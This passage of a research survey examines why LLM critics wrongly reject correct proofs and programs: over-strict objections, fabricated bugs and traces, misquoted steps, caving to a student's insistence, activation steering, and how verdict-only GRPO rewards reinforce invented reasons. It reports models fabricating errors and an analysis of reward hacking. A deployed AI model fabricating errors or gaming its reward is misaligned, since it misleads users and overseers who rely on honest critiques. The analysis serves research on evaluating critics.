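The scheme also has no category for an invented mistake. Kong and colleagues sort errors in proofs into ten types, including false mathematical claims and faulty computations, but they applied those types to the errors critics missed, not to the ones critics alleged. If GPT-5.5-xhigh had made an arithmetic error and rejected a proof because of it, the rejection would belong under "other", which contains only one case, unless someone had classified it as over-strict.

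Their example of a mismatch shows how easily a false claim could end up in a milder category. A proof builds the Borel σ-algebra on the real line from closed intervals, and the critic expects open ones. (The Borel σ-algebra is the smallest collection of sets that contains the open intervals and is closed under complements and countable unions.) Both starting points give the same collection, because

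[a, b] = ⋂ₙ (a − 1/n, b + 1/n) and (a, b) = ⋃ₙ [a + 1/n, b − 1/n],

where the second union runs over those n large enough for the interval to exist.

Kong and colleagues' over-strictness category includes both over-strict objections and fabricated errors. For example, a critic is over-strict if it writes "the proof should explain why closed intervals are enough", but it fabricates an error if it rejects the proof by falsely claiming that "closed intervals do not generate the Borel σ-algebra". The "equivalent boundary convention" in their definition is ambiguous in the same way, since a critic can ask for a convention to be explained or wrongly call it an error.

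Even so, the 94 cases are good evidence that the critic did not regularly fabricate errors by miscalculating or misreading the proofs. If it had, whoever sorted the rejections would probably have needed the label "other" more than once. Kong and colleagues describe GPT-5.5-xhigh as often treating conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and unimportant notation as serious errors, but complaints about omissions and notation can still be true. The cases are weaker evidence that all 94 objections were true.

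VerifierBench also encouraged over-strict objections by including an instruction to judge conservatively and favoring borderline proofs. A routine derivation that a proof omits is the obvious target for such objections.

Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the weaker critic, seems to fail differently from the other model. Both models judged the same set, yet all five mismatches of interpretation came from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which made only 17 false rejections. This split is unlikely to be chance. Intern-S2-Preview-35B may misinterpret more solutions but make fewer false rejections overall because its standard is permissive.

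Two smaller accounts also describe over-strictness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of the quality of model-written proofs, researchers manually inspected 17 solutions on which their verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The verifier had wrongly accepted ten and wrongly rejected three. Two of the three rejected solutions validly reused an argument for an analogous case, but the verifier rejected them for not spelling out the analogy. In the third, a reader had to add an assumption to understand the solution as intended. None of the three rejections looks like it rests on an invented mistake, but three cases from a sample of disagreements can't establish a rate.

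*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes one researcher's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to attack claims in economic theory. The false alarms it reports are mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality. The researcher identified them personally and did not measure how reliable those judgments were, so the account is useful for showing what kinds of false alarms occur, but not how often.

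A critic can seem far too harsh and still be right. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected the reasoning behind 181 of 195 correct answers. Human reviewers checked eight of the rejections and agreed with all eight. If those eight were a random sample, as many as 31% of the rejections could still be false at the 95% confidence level, but it is implausible that most of them were.

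### Wrong traces through correct programs

A reader can check program code more reliably than a proof, because anyone can run it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The two then argued before a weaker model acting as judge. The tasks were competitive-programming problems and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Tests or an exact comparison with the hidden grid determine whether the answer is right.

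Elasky and colleagues call a critic's disagreement with a correct answer a "fabricated objection". They report such objections in 0.8% and 1.7% of debates for the two ARC critics, and in 3.0% to 10.7% for the three programming critics. These percentages are based on counts of verdicts, and the denominator includes debates about wrong answers. The table converts them into false-rejection rates.

| Task | Critic | Share of all debates | Share of correct answers | Approximate number |
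|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1 |
| ARC | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b | 3.0% | 4.4% | 29 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | 3.5% | 4.7% | 34 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 10.7% | 16.4% | 106 |

False rejections on ARC were very rare, and the three that occurred are too few to show what such objections usually contain.

In a separate exercise, Claude Opus read transcripts and filled in a questionnaire on, among other things, whether the critic had done its own derivation and whether it had constructed an argument for a wrong conclusion. It found that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-122B had traced the program wrongly in 65% to 85% of their false rejections. The review did not cover the objections of Qwen3.5-35B, the critic that made the most.

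No human checked a sample of Claude's labels. Elasky and colleagues also added categories during the review without rereading the earlier transcripts, and they warn against taking the absolute rates at face value. The tests do provide some protection, because if a program passes all of them and the critic's trace shows it failing on the problem's own example, the trace must contain a mistake, even if the reviewer misidentifies the mistake.

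In one published case, the program correctly outputs 3 for the first example. The critic, Qwen3.5-122B, stepped through the loop but left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass. In its trace, a condition that should have become true stayed false, and the program printed −1. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. This is a clear case of a fabricated error, because the critic attributed its own mistake to the program.

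Judges also invented bugs. One judge claimed that another working program would corrupt the last element of a list, because Python treats the index −1 as the last element. The line just above the one it quoted prevents the index from being −1 there. The proposer and the critic had both described this part of the code correctly, but the judge overruled them. Its prompt required a specific failing input to reject a solution, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this requirement encouraged it to make one up.

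Fabricated details can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In another debate, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when n = 0. The judge made a table that listed a special case for zero, which the program did not have, and passed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The review found that judges who wrongly accepted a program had often repeated a debater's claims without checking them, while those who wrongly rejected one had usually built a plausible argument for the wrong conclusion. A long, detailed derivation in a critique is therefore weak evidence that the objection is sound.

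Elasky and colleagues think false rejections are rarer on ARC because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, whereas a made-up trace can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run the code. That explanation is reasonable but untested. No critic in the study worked on both tasks, and the ARC critics were the more capable models, so the difference could be due to the models, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

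### Misquoted steps

None of these studies reports a separate count of misquotations, but one of the three false rejections on ARC is a clear example. The critic, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out the right rule and predicted a row of the grid identical to the proposer's. It then claimed that the proposer's row contained a 7, a value that never appears in the example outputs. The row had a 6 in that position. The proposer quoted the row again in its rebuttal, but the critic repeated the claim. Its reasoning about the puzzle was correct throughout, so a model can solve a problem and still misread someone else's solution.

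Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier checks for misquotation by checking whether the proof's text supports an objection. But the result is combined into a single score for the whole critique, and a rejected valid proof scores 0 regardless of what the critique contains. Publishing the results of that check separately for the 95 rejections by GPT-5.5-xhigh would give a first estimate of how often a strong critic misquotes proofs.

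Some objections misrepresent a proof because the critic sees only part of it. Nie and colleagues note that judging pieces of a proof in isolation can produce spurious failures. Suppose that step 2 assumes n is even and step 5 uses the fact that n/2 is an integer. A critic that sees only step 5 may object that n could be odd, which is reasonable given that step alone, but step 2 already rules it out. A count of misquotations would need to separate such cases from those in which the critic misrepresented the proof despite having the whole text.

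### Too high a standard or an invented mistake

The rules of each task largely determine which kind of false objection a critic can make. Elasky and colleagues told the programming critics that only correct output mattered, that they should not argue about speed or memory, and that any reasonable interpretation of the problem was acceptable. These rules left almost no room for over-strict objections, so a critic that rejected a working program had to claim a failure that did not exist. On VerifierBench, a critic could reject a proof just by saying that a step needed more justification. The same model, with the same habits, would therefore probably invent failures on the programming task and make over-strict objections to the proofs.

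The critic's capability probably matters too. The evidence for over-strictness comes mainly from GPT-5.5-xhigh, which can write many of the proofs it is judging, while the evidence for wrong traces comes from the weaker gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-122B. But the misread grid came from Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model when it was released, so a strong critic can fabricate errors too. The VerifierBench sorting is evidence that one strong critic rarely fabricates errors when judging proofs. If the sorting is right, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected at most one of roughly 450 valid proofs for something other than over-strictness. If some of the 94 objections were false claims sorted into a milder category, the true number is higher, and no published data shows by how much.

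Some strong models are too generous rather than too strict. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found that several of seven model judges scored more generously than 48 experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs when the experts passed 67.7%. The comparison used only scores, so it doesn't show whether the judges invented errors in their comments, which even a generous judge can do. But it does mean that "strong critics ask for too much" is true of GPT-5.5-xhigh and perhaps a few other models, and not of Claude.

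Evidence from published research is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues observe that experts confirm some of the errors that model-based checkers find in papers, but that the checkers have low precision, so many of the reported errors do not hold up. These false reports could be pedantic objections, invented ones or both.

The evidence better supports over-strictness as the explanation when a critic like GPT-5.5-xhigh rejects correct advanced proofs, and invention when weaker models have to trace a calculation or a program. The school and competition solutions in ProcessBench fall between these cases, and Qwen3-8B rejects about a fifth of the correct ones. They consist largely of calculations, like the programming task, but a critic can also complain about a missing explanation. The two rejections that Zhou and colleagues print, over the sides of a rectangle and a rounded square, are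 closer to quibbles than to wrong traces, but two examples are too few to show how common each kind is.

gpt-oss-120b could provide a more direct comparison. As a critic, it rejects 4.8% of the valid proofs on VerifierBench and 4.4% of the correct programs in the debate study. Most of the program rejections rested on wrong traces. Reading its VerifierBench rejections and recording whether each objection was true would show whether it also invents mistakes in proofs or mainly asks for more detail.

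## Experiments on what tips a critic toward rejection

The text of a false rejection shows the critic's objection but not what caused it. Researchers can investigate the cause by changing one thing, such as the critic's prompt or internal state, and counting how many correct solutions it then rejects. Almost all of these experiments count verdicts, and only a handful of printed critiques show whether the extra rejections cite fabricated errors.

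### Instructions to be critical

On ProcessBench, Zhou and colleagues compared the benchmark's own basic prompt with a stricter one that adds "Be as critical as possible" and instructions to verify, recalculate or reflect on each paragraph. For Hard2Verify, they adapted a strict prompt from Pandit and colleagues that describes the model as a "strict, reliable math grader" and asks for the first incorrect paragraph.

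| Critic | Solutions | Correct solutions accepted: basic prompt | Strict prompt | Errors located: basic prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 84.2% | 58.4% | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | OlympiadBench | 78.8% | 49.6% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 83.0% | 85.0% | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | OlympiadBench | 76.1% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-thinking | Hard2Verify | 94.0% | 78.6% | 12.8% | 18.0% |

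The strict prompt made Qwen3-1.7B reject many more correct solutions and only slightly improved its ability to find errors. On MATH, its false rejections rose from 64 to 169 out of 406 correct solutions, while it located the error in about 21 more of the 594 flawed ones. Its F1 still rose from 24.7 to 27.5, because F1 depends mostly on the lower of its accuracies on correct and flawed solutions. Across all four ProcessBench subsets, the model rejected 488 of the 1,179 correct solutions, up from 185.

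The strict prompt clearly affected Qwen3-8B differently from Qwen3-1.7B. With the strict prompt, Qwen3-8B rejected 206 correct solutions, compared with 221 before, and located more errors on every subset. The drop in false rejections may not be real, because the gain on correct MATH solutions was eight solutions in a single run, which could easily be chance.

One explanation is that the prompt combines instructions to be harsh and to recalculate, and that recalculating helps only a model that can do the mathematics. A capable critic that redoes a doubtful step will often find that the step is right, while a weak critic may make a new mistake and attribute it to the solution. Compute use, which grows with the amount of text, fits this explanation. It rose by 27% for Qwen3-8B and by 12% for Qwen3-1.7B, so the larger model probably did more of the extra checking. Testing each instruction in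 a separate prompt would show whether this explanation is right.

The Hard2Verify result also suggests that strict instructions can make Qwen3-8B reject more correct solutions. In its reasoning mode, with a prompt that demands strictness but not recalculation, it rejected an average of nine of the 42 correct solutions instead of two or three. It also wrote slightly less. A majority vote over eight critiques raised acceptance back to 92.1%, so many of the added rejections varied from run to run.

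With stronger critics, a higher count of "false" rejections can be a good sign, because the rejections may expose labeling mistakes. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tests a deliberately strict procedure and manually reviews proofs that critics rejected but the dataset labeled correct. It reports that most of these rejections by GPT-5-mini and stronger models had found real, critical errors that the annotators had missed. The same strictness led many smaller models to make large numbers of unwarranted rejections.

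The person asking can also push a critic toward rejection. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models correct solutions to truss problems, which ask for the forces in a framework of bars. In the prompt, a student insists that the work is wrong, claims that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagree with it, and asks where the mistake is. The models rejected between 1.6% and 50.0% of the correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves.

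These models had shown that they could do the mathematics, so inability is a poor explanation for the high rates. But Apostolakis and colleagues did not also ask about the same correct solutions in a neutral way, and some models may have rejected many of them without any pressure. A model that gives in to the student has to blame a particular step, which may lead it to fabricate an error. The researchers scored only the verdict and the step number, so they did not count how many explanations contained fabricated errors.

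### Editing the critic's internal state

The steering study by Zhou and colleagues, from May 2026, leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's internal computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Critics usually leave a blank line between their comments on one step and the next. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the hidden state at this blank line already carries a tendency to accept or reject the coming step. They tested the idea as follows:

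1. They took 500 solutions labeled fully correct from ActPRM, a dataset with automatically produced step labels, and had the critic write 16 critiques of each. They kept solutions that the critic accepted in some critiques and rejected in others.
2. They searched each critique for the paragraph that judged the relevant step, using the paragraph number and words such as "correct" or "issue". They recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before that paragraph.
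3. They averaged the states before true acceptances, averaged the states before false rejections, and subtracted: d = h̄(true acceptance) − h̄(false rejection).
4. While the critic wrote new critiques, they added a multiple of d to the hidden state h at every blank line and rescaled the result to its original length: h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Because of the rescaling, the edit changes the direction of the hidden state but not its size.

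At the best setting, this edit reduced Qwen3-8B's over-critical mistakes on MATH by 56.5%. The model originally rejected 69 of the 406 correct solutions, so the reduction means 39 fewer false rejections and an acceptance rate of about 92.6%. The effect grew smoothly with the strength of the edit and was concentrated around layer 22 of 36. A vector built the same way from flawed solutions made the critic stricter and reduced its under-critical mistakes by up to 33.3%.

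The 56.5% is probably optimistic, because it is the best result from a sweep over layers and five strengths on the same solutions. A critic that accepts more correct steps also tends to accept more faulty ones.

To limit that drawback, Zhou and colleagues built a selective version, VerifySteer. A small classifier reads the hidden states for the problem and solution, estimates whether the solution is correct, and chooses the direction of the edit. The method then edits the hidden states only at blank lines where they don't already point that way. Combined with the strict prompt, it reduced Qwen3-8B's false rejections on ProcessBench only from 206 to 199. Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 488 to 384, which is still twice as many as with the basic prompt and no steering. VerifySteer raises F1 mainly by finding more errors, so the experiment is more useful for understanding how rejections arise than for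 preventing them.

Steering changes the critique as well as the verdict. In the rectangle example, the steered Qwen3-8B wrote that the diagram labels the top as 4 yards and the left side as 5 yards, and it accepted the area. In the 2.8284 example, it no longer objected to the precision and instead noted that the decimal agrees with √8.

Steering the critic toward strictness changed how much work it did. One flawed solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unsteered critic repeated the bad arithmetic and approved it, while the steered critic recalculated and got the correct answer, x + 59. The strict direction may therefore encode something like checking a step as well as rejecting it. Only four printed examples show how the text changes, which is too few to tell how often steering replaces a fabricated error with a sound comment.

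### Whether the inclination comes before the reasons

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the critic is already inclined toward a verdict before it writes its reasons. At the blank line, the critic has written nothing about the next step, so if changing the state there changes the judgment, something present at that point must influence the judgment. Even without editing, the states differ enough that a simple classifier can learn to distinguish those that precede correct rejections from those that precede false acceptances. Choosing solutions that received both verdicts makes it less likely that the vector merely separates easy solutions from hard ones.

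This is good evidence that a critic often leans toward one verdict before it starts a paragraph, but that leaning isn't necessarily a prejudice. By then the model has read the whole solution, including the step in question, and has usually commented on earlier steps. It may already have made a mistake about that step, which it then gives as its reason.

The timing is also less precise than it sounds, because the edit applies to every blank line. If the critic leaves a blank line between its analysis and its conclusion, or before its final answer, the edit can change the verdict after the critic has written its reasons. Editing only the blank line before the disputed step would be more informative.

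Steering may change the critic's written reasons first, and those reasons may then change the verdict, because a model's later output depends on what it has already written. A changed verdict therefore doesn't show that the critic ignores its own text. To test whether the reasons matter, one could take the critique from an unsteered rejection, stop it just before the verdict, and let a steered model finish it. If the steered model still rejected the solution, that would suggest the verdict depends heavily on the written reasons.

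Experiments on other kinds of judges support this caution. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports on 41 language models that judge responses in general, not just mathematics. Editing their internal states first flipped the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, before the point where the verdict could first be read off. Layer 22 of Qwen3-8B is at a similar depth, 61%. An edit that changes the verdict may therefore act on information that the model later uses to reach its verdict.

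*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives the text a larger role. The judges in that study had to write their reasoning before their verdict, and the paper argues that the verdict only restates a commitment already made in that reasoning. This is compatible with the steering result, since a critic could lean toward rejection, write reasons that fit, and then be bound by what it wrote. The text's role matters for training because rewarding correct verdicts can indirectly improve the reasons only if the reasons affect the verdict.

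### Solutions that look unfamiliar

The wording of a solution may also make a critic more likely to reject it. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rectify Evaluation Preference* using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a particular model. If the model assigns probability pₜ to the t-th of N tokens, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pₜ). For example, the perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4.

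Tian and colleagues had three models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, solve the same MATH problems. They kept sets of three solutions, one from each model, that reached the same final answer. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions, half of them correct. The table gives the share of correct solutions that each critic rejected.

| Critic | Solutions by Qwen2-7B | Solutions by Llama-3.1-8B | Solutions by Mistral-7B |
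|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.3% | 17.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 27.0% | 52.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1% | 6.7% | 5.1% |

Qwen2-7B rejected Mistral's correct solutions almost five times as often as its own. Llama-3.1-8B rejected its own solutions about as often as Qwen's, so a preference for a model's own work doesn't explain all of the results. Mistral-7B accepted nearly everything, including about 90% of the flawed solutions.

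When Tian and colleagues sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity, all three critics were more lenient toward predictable solutions. They measured leniency as the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate, so leniency can fall because a critic catches more flawed solutions, even if it rejects no more correct ones.

The study also does not establish whether perplexity causes the rejections. The matched solutions share a problem and a final answer, but they can differ in clarity and completeness. Both Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rejected Mistral's solutions most often, perhaps because those solutions were harder to follow. Some may also have contained flaws, since the correctness labels came from final answers and an automatic step checker, without expert review. Rewriting a correct solution in a less predictable style without changing any mathematical step would test this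 more directly.

Tian and colleagues then trained the critics with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each critique's reward with the average for the same solution. They used both the standard form and a perplexity-aware version. The reward depended on the verdict and, for flawed solutions, on identifying the first faulty step. The table averages the false-rejection rates over the three sets of solutions.

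| Critic | Before training | Standard GRPO | Perplexity-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 18.1% | 42.9% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 42.8% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 47.9% | 43.5% |

Standard training made all three critics more accurate overall but also more likely to reject correct solutions. Qwen2-7B's false acceptances fell from 52.5% to 7.6%, while its false rejections more than doubled. Its accuracy still rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, so accuracy alone does not reveal the increase in false rejections.

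The perplexity-aware version gives more weight to verdicts that go against the bias. If a correct solution has twice the average perplexity of the correct solutions that the critic accepted, the learning signal for accepting it doubles. Oddly, the weights also penalize the critic less for rejecting an unfamiliar correct solution than a familiar one, although the unfamiliar ones are those that need protection from wrong rejection.

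With this training, Qwen2-7B's false-rejection rates on Mistral's solutions and on its own differed by 9.2 points, compared with 20.3 points after standard GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding gap grew slightly, from 8.6 to 10.8 points, so the method did not consistently narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar authors.

The new method also averages the training loss separately for correct and flawed solutions, so that neither group dominates. Without this separate averaging, Qwen2-7B's false-rejection rate was 33.5%, which suggests that the perplexity weights help. But when Tian and colleagues removed the weights and kept the separate averaging, the two kinds of mistake were noticeably more balanced than under the full method, although accuracy fell. Reducing a critic's bias toward rejection therefore doesn't require correcting for perplexity, and the method's success is only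 weak evidence that perplexity caused the bias.

### Hard problems and the critic's own wrong answers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as the steering work, examined the problem, the solution's author and the critic together. In it, 14 open models and GPT-4o solved problems and judged one another's solutions. The 2,347 mathematics problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic to competition questions. The study defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate, with 64 attempts per model.

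Critics accepted fewer correct solutions as the problems became harder, but their ability to reject incorrect ones showed no consistent trend. The decline in acceptance also appeared with two models in reasoning mode, with the much larger Qwen3-235B, and with three different prompts.

Some of this decline may reflect real flaws in the solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right, but the ProcessBench annotations showed that such solutions contain faulty steps more often on harder problems. A critic that caught these mistakes would therefore appear to make more false rejections on harder problems.

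Zhou, Xu and colleagues give another explanation. Critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer is more often wrong on hard problems. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for solving mistakes in GPT-4o's critiques, and it found them in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. The set of critiques is too large to have come from the mathematics problems alone, so this percentage also covers general-knowledge and verbal-reasoning questions.

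Some fabricated errors come directly from a critic's own solving mistakes, when it rejects a correct solution for disagreeing with its wrong answer. But the other 60.9% of the false rejections had no such mistake, according to GPT-4.1-mini. These may include over-strict objections and misquotations, which the analysis did not count.

One published example is a probability puzzle. Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five differently colored balls. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Two of the six balls Bob chooses from have the color that Alice moved, and returning either makes the bags match, so the probability that the bags match is 2/6, or 1/3.

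GPT-4o agreed that there were six outcomes and that two were favorable, but it still rejected the answer of 1/3. It gave 1/5 instead, arguing that Bob had to return one specific ball out of six, which would make the probability 1/6.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues treat this as comparing a correct solution with a wrong reference answer, but it fits the steering study's account at least as well. GPT-4o wrote that the solution's conclusion was incorrect before it mentioned 1/5, and nothing in its earlier analysis leads to that number. It could have solved the problem wrongly before writing, or produced the number to support a rejection it was already likely to make.

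The strength of the model that wrote the solution had a milder effect on false rejections. On problems that every model had solved at least once, most critics accepted more than 70% of the correct solutions, and acceptance approached 100% for solutions by the strongest models. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found that two of the critics rejected correct solutions most often when Mistral-7B had written them. Critics also accepted incorrect solutions more often when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

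Stronger critics were more accurate overall, but only slightly more accurate on hard problems. Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% of one group of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored around 70% as critics. That score averages accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, so it doesn't show whether the better solver made fewer false rejections. Current frontier models can solve far more of these problems, so wrong reference answers should be a smaller source of false rejections for them.

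## Why a reward for the verdict alone leaves the critique text free

Training may encourage critics to fabricate errors, because the usual reward depends only on the verdict. A critic that rejects a flawed solution gets the same reward whether it found the real error or invented one. This reward alone does not explain why critics also fabricate errors in correct solutions, since it penalizes an invented error that leads to a rejection.

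### What the reward depends on

Let x be a problem together with a solution, and let y be its label, "correct" or "incorrect". The critic writes a text t and then a verdict v. A verdict-only reward is

R(t, v) = 1 if v = y, and 0 if v ≠ y.

The condition does not depend on the critique text t, so two critiques that end in the same verdict v earn the same reward, R(t, v) = R(t′, v), even if t describes a real error and t′ an invented one.

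The text can still affect the reward by affecting the verdict. If the critic writes t with probability π(t | x) and then gives the right verdict with probability π(y | x, t), its expected reward on x is

J(x) = Σₜ π(t | x) π(y | x, t).

Training on this reward favors critiques that tend to lead to the right verdict, but it does not distinguish between critiques that do so equally often. On a flawed solution, a critic that always rejects has an expected reward of 1, whether it describes the real error or invents one. Since 1 is the maximum, the critic that invents an error cannot increase its reward by describing the real one instead. Shao and colleagues noticed this problem while training their proof critic and added a meta-verifier to address it.

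### Eight critiques of one flawed solution

The practical effect depends on how training turns rewards into changes in the model. Many critics, including DeepCritic and DeepSeekMath-V2, learn through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method that Tian and colleagues used. The critic writes a group of G critiques of the same solution, and each critique gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

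Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ = (1/G) Σ Rⱼ and σ = √((1/G) Σ (Rⱼ − μ)²).

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and critiques with a negative advantage less likely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method assigns the same advantage to every token in a critique, so a false sentence in the middle gets the same advantage as the verdict at the end.

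Take the earlier quadratic with a wrong last step:

1. x² − 6x + 5 = 0
2. (x − 3)² = 4
3. x = 5 or x = −1

The second root should be 1, so the label is "incorrect" and the first wrong step is step 3. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques. Three reject the solution because the second root is wrong, which is the real error. Two reject it for invented errors in step 2, such as the claim that the right side "should be 14". One rejects step 3 for an invented error, claiming that the root 5 is wrong because 3 + 2 is 6. The last two accept the solution.

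With a verdict-only reward, the six rejections get 1 and the two acceptances get 0. The mean is 0.75 and σ is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each rejection has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each acceptance has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73. The claim that the right side should be 14 is reinforced as much as the correct diagnosis. The critique text is free in the sense that the reward doesn't depend on it, but training still changes it.

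If the reward is multiplied by a score that is 1 when the stated reasons are sound and 0 when they are not, only the three genuine diagnoses still earn 1. The mean falls to 0.375 and σ becomes about 0.484, so those three get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The table also shows a reward for naming the right step, as in DeepCritic.

| Critique of the flawed solution | Number | Verdict only | Step number | Verdict × sound reasons |
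|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects step 3 for the real error | 3 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| Rejects step 3 for an invented error | 1 | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Rejects step 2 for an invented error | 2 | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| Accepts the solution | 2 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Multiplying treats a rejection based on an invented error as no better than a wrong acceptance. Adding a bonus for sound reasons is milder. Wang, Wang and colleagues give 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and an extra λ, between 0 and 1, if the reasons also match a human's. With λ = 0.5, the advantages for the eight critiques would be +0.96 for finding the real error, +0.11 for inventing one and −1.61 for accepting the solution, so training would still slightly reinforce invented errors. With λ = 1, the advantage for inventing an error would be −0.16.

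The verdict reward also stops influencing the critique text once all the verdicts are right. If all eight critiques reject the flawed solution, four for the real error and four for invented ones, every reward equals the mean. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, note that such a group has zero advantages and contributes nothing to learning, apart from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the starting model invented half of its reasons, that penalty would help keep it inventing them. A score for sound reasons would give +1 to the four critiques that found the real error and −1 to the four that invented one.

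### Asking for the first wrong step

A reward for the step number is harder to earn by accident. Yang and colleagues gave DeepCritic a reward of 1.0 when its final answer matched the label, which was the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if the solution was correct. Any other answer earned 0.0. In the example, the two critiques that report an error in step 2 lose their reward. Four critiques now earn 1 and four earn 0, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1, respectively.

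The critique that added 3 and 2 wrongly still receives the reward because it names step 3. Its advantage rises from +0.58 to +1 because fewer critiques receive the reward. The DeepCritic critique of the four even integers, which named the expected step for a false reason, would also receive the full reward under this rule.

The step number helps less if a critic can guess it easily. A six-step solution has seven possible answers, counting "no error", so a uniform guess would be right one time in seven, compared with one in two for the verdict alone. Real guesses are likely to do better, since a critic may recognize that a step looks suspicious, perhaps because the calculation is long or the answer is odd, without being able to say what is wrong.

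### The same reward on a correct solution

If the last root is changed back to 1, the label becomes "correct". Suppose six critiques then accept the solution and two reject it, one claiming that the right side "should be 14" and the other misquoting step 2 as (x − 3)² = −4. Each acceptance gets +0.58 and each rejection gets −1.73, so the reward penalizes both fabricated errors even though nobody reads the critiques.

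This asymmetry limits what the loophole can explain. A critic can invent an error in a flawed solution and still be rewarded for the right verdict, but it gets no reward when an invented error leads it to reject a correct solution. The reward therefore does constrain the text of false rejections, though crudely. It penalizes an over-strict complaint about a missing ± as heavily as a fabricated claim, and it doesn't penalize a critique that invents a small slip, calls it harmless and accepts the solution.

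Graded scores reduce the penalty for a mild false objection. Shao and colleagues' score reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's score and s the expert's, each 0, 0.5 or 1. A critic that gives a valid proof 0.5 because of an invented minor error still gets half the reward. Suppose four critiques score a valid proof 0, two score it 0.5 and two score it 1. The mean reward is 0.375, so the critiques that gave 0.5 get an advantage of +0.30 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training would then encourage the mild false objection because it gets a higher reward than the harsher ones in the group.

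### Why fabricated errors could persist anyway

Verdict-only training penalizes false rejections of correct solutions, but the penalty is not always strong enough to prevent them. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, standard GRPO increased false rejections in all three critics. This result is based only on verdicts, so it does not show whether fabricated errors became more common.

A habit learned on flawed solutions may carry over to correct ones, because the critic does not have the label when it writes. If training on flawed solutions reinforces confident objections to any step that looks odd, the critic may object in the same way when the odd-looking step is valid. A direct test of this conjecture would train two critics to reject the same flawed solutions, one with real reasons and one with invented reasons, and compare their objections to correct solutions.

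Work on other tasks makes the conjecture plausible. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify reward-hacking behaviors learned in earlier fine-tuning. He and colleagues trained a model to write formal proofs and found that GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely. It almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones, although every correct proof earned the same reward. If a critic's most likely way of rejecting a solution is a stock complaint, a similar bias could favor that complaint over a rarer but accurate diagnosis. But He and colleagues attribute the bias to the optimizer rather than the GRPO formula, and it may not work the same way for critiques.

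Wrong labels are a more direct explanation. Suppose a program labels the correct quadratic solution "incorrect" because it does not recognize "x = 5 or x = 1" as equivalent to the stored answer. A critique then earns 1 for rejecting the solution and 0 for accepting it. The solution has no error, so every critique that earns the reward must reject it without a valid reason.

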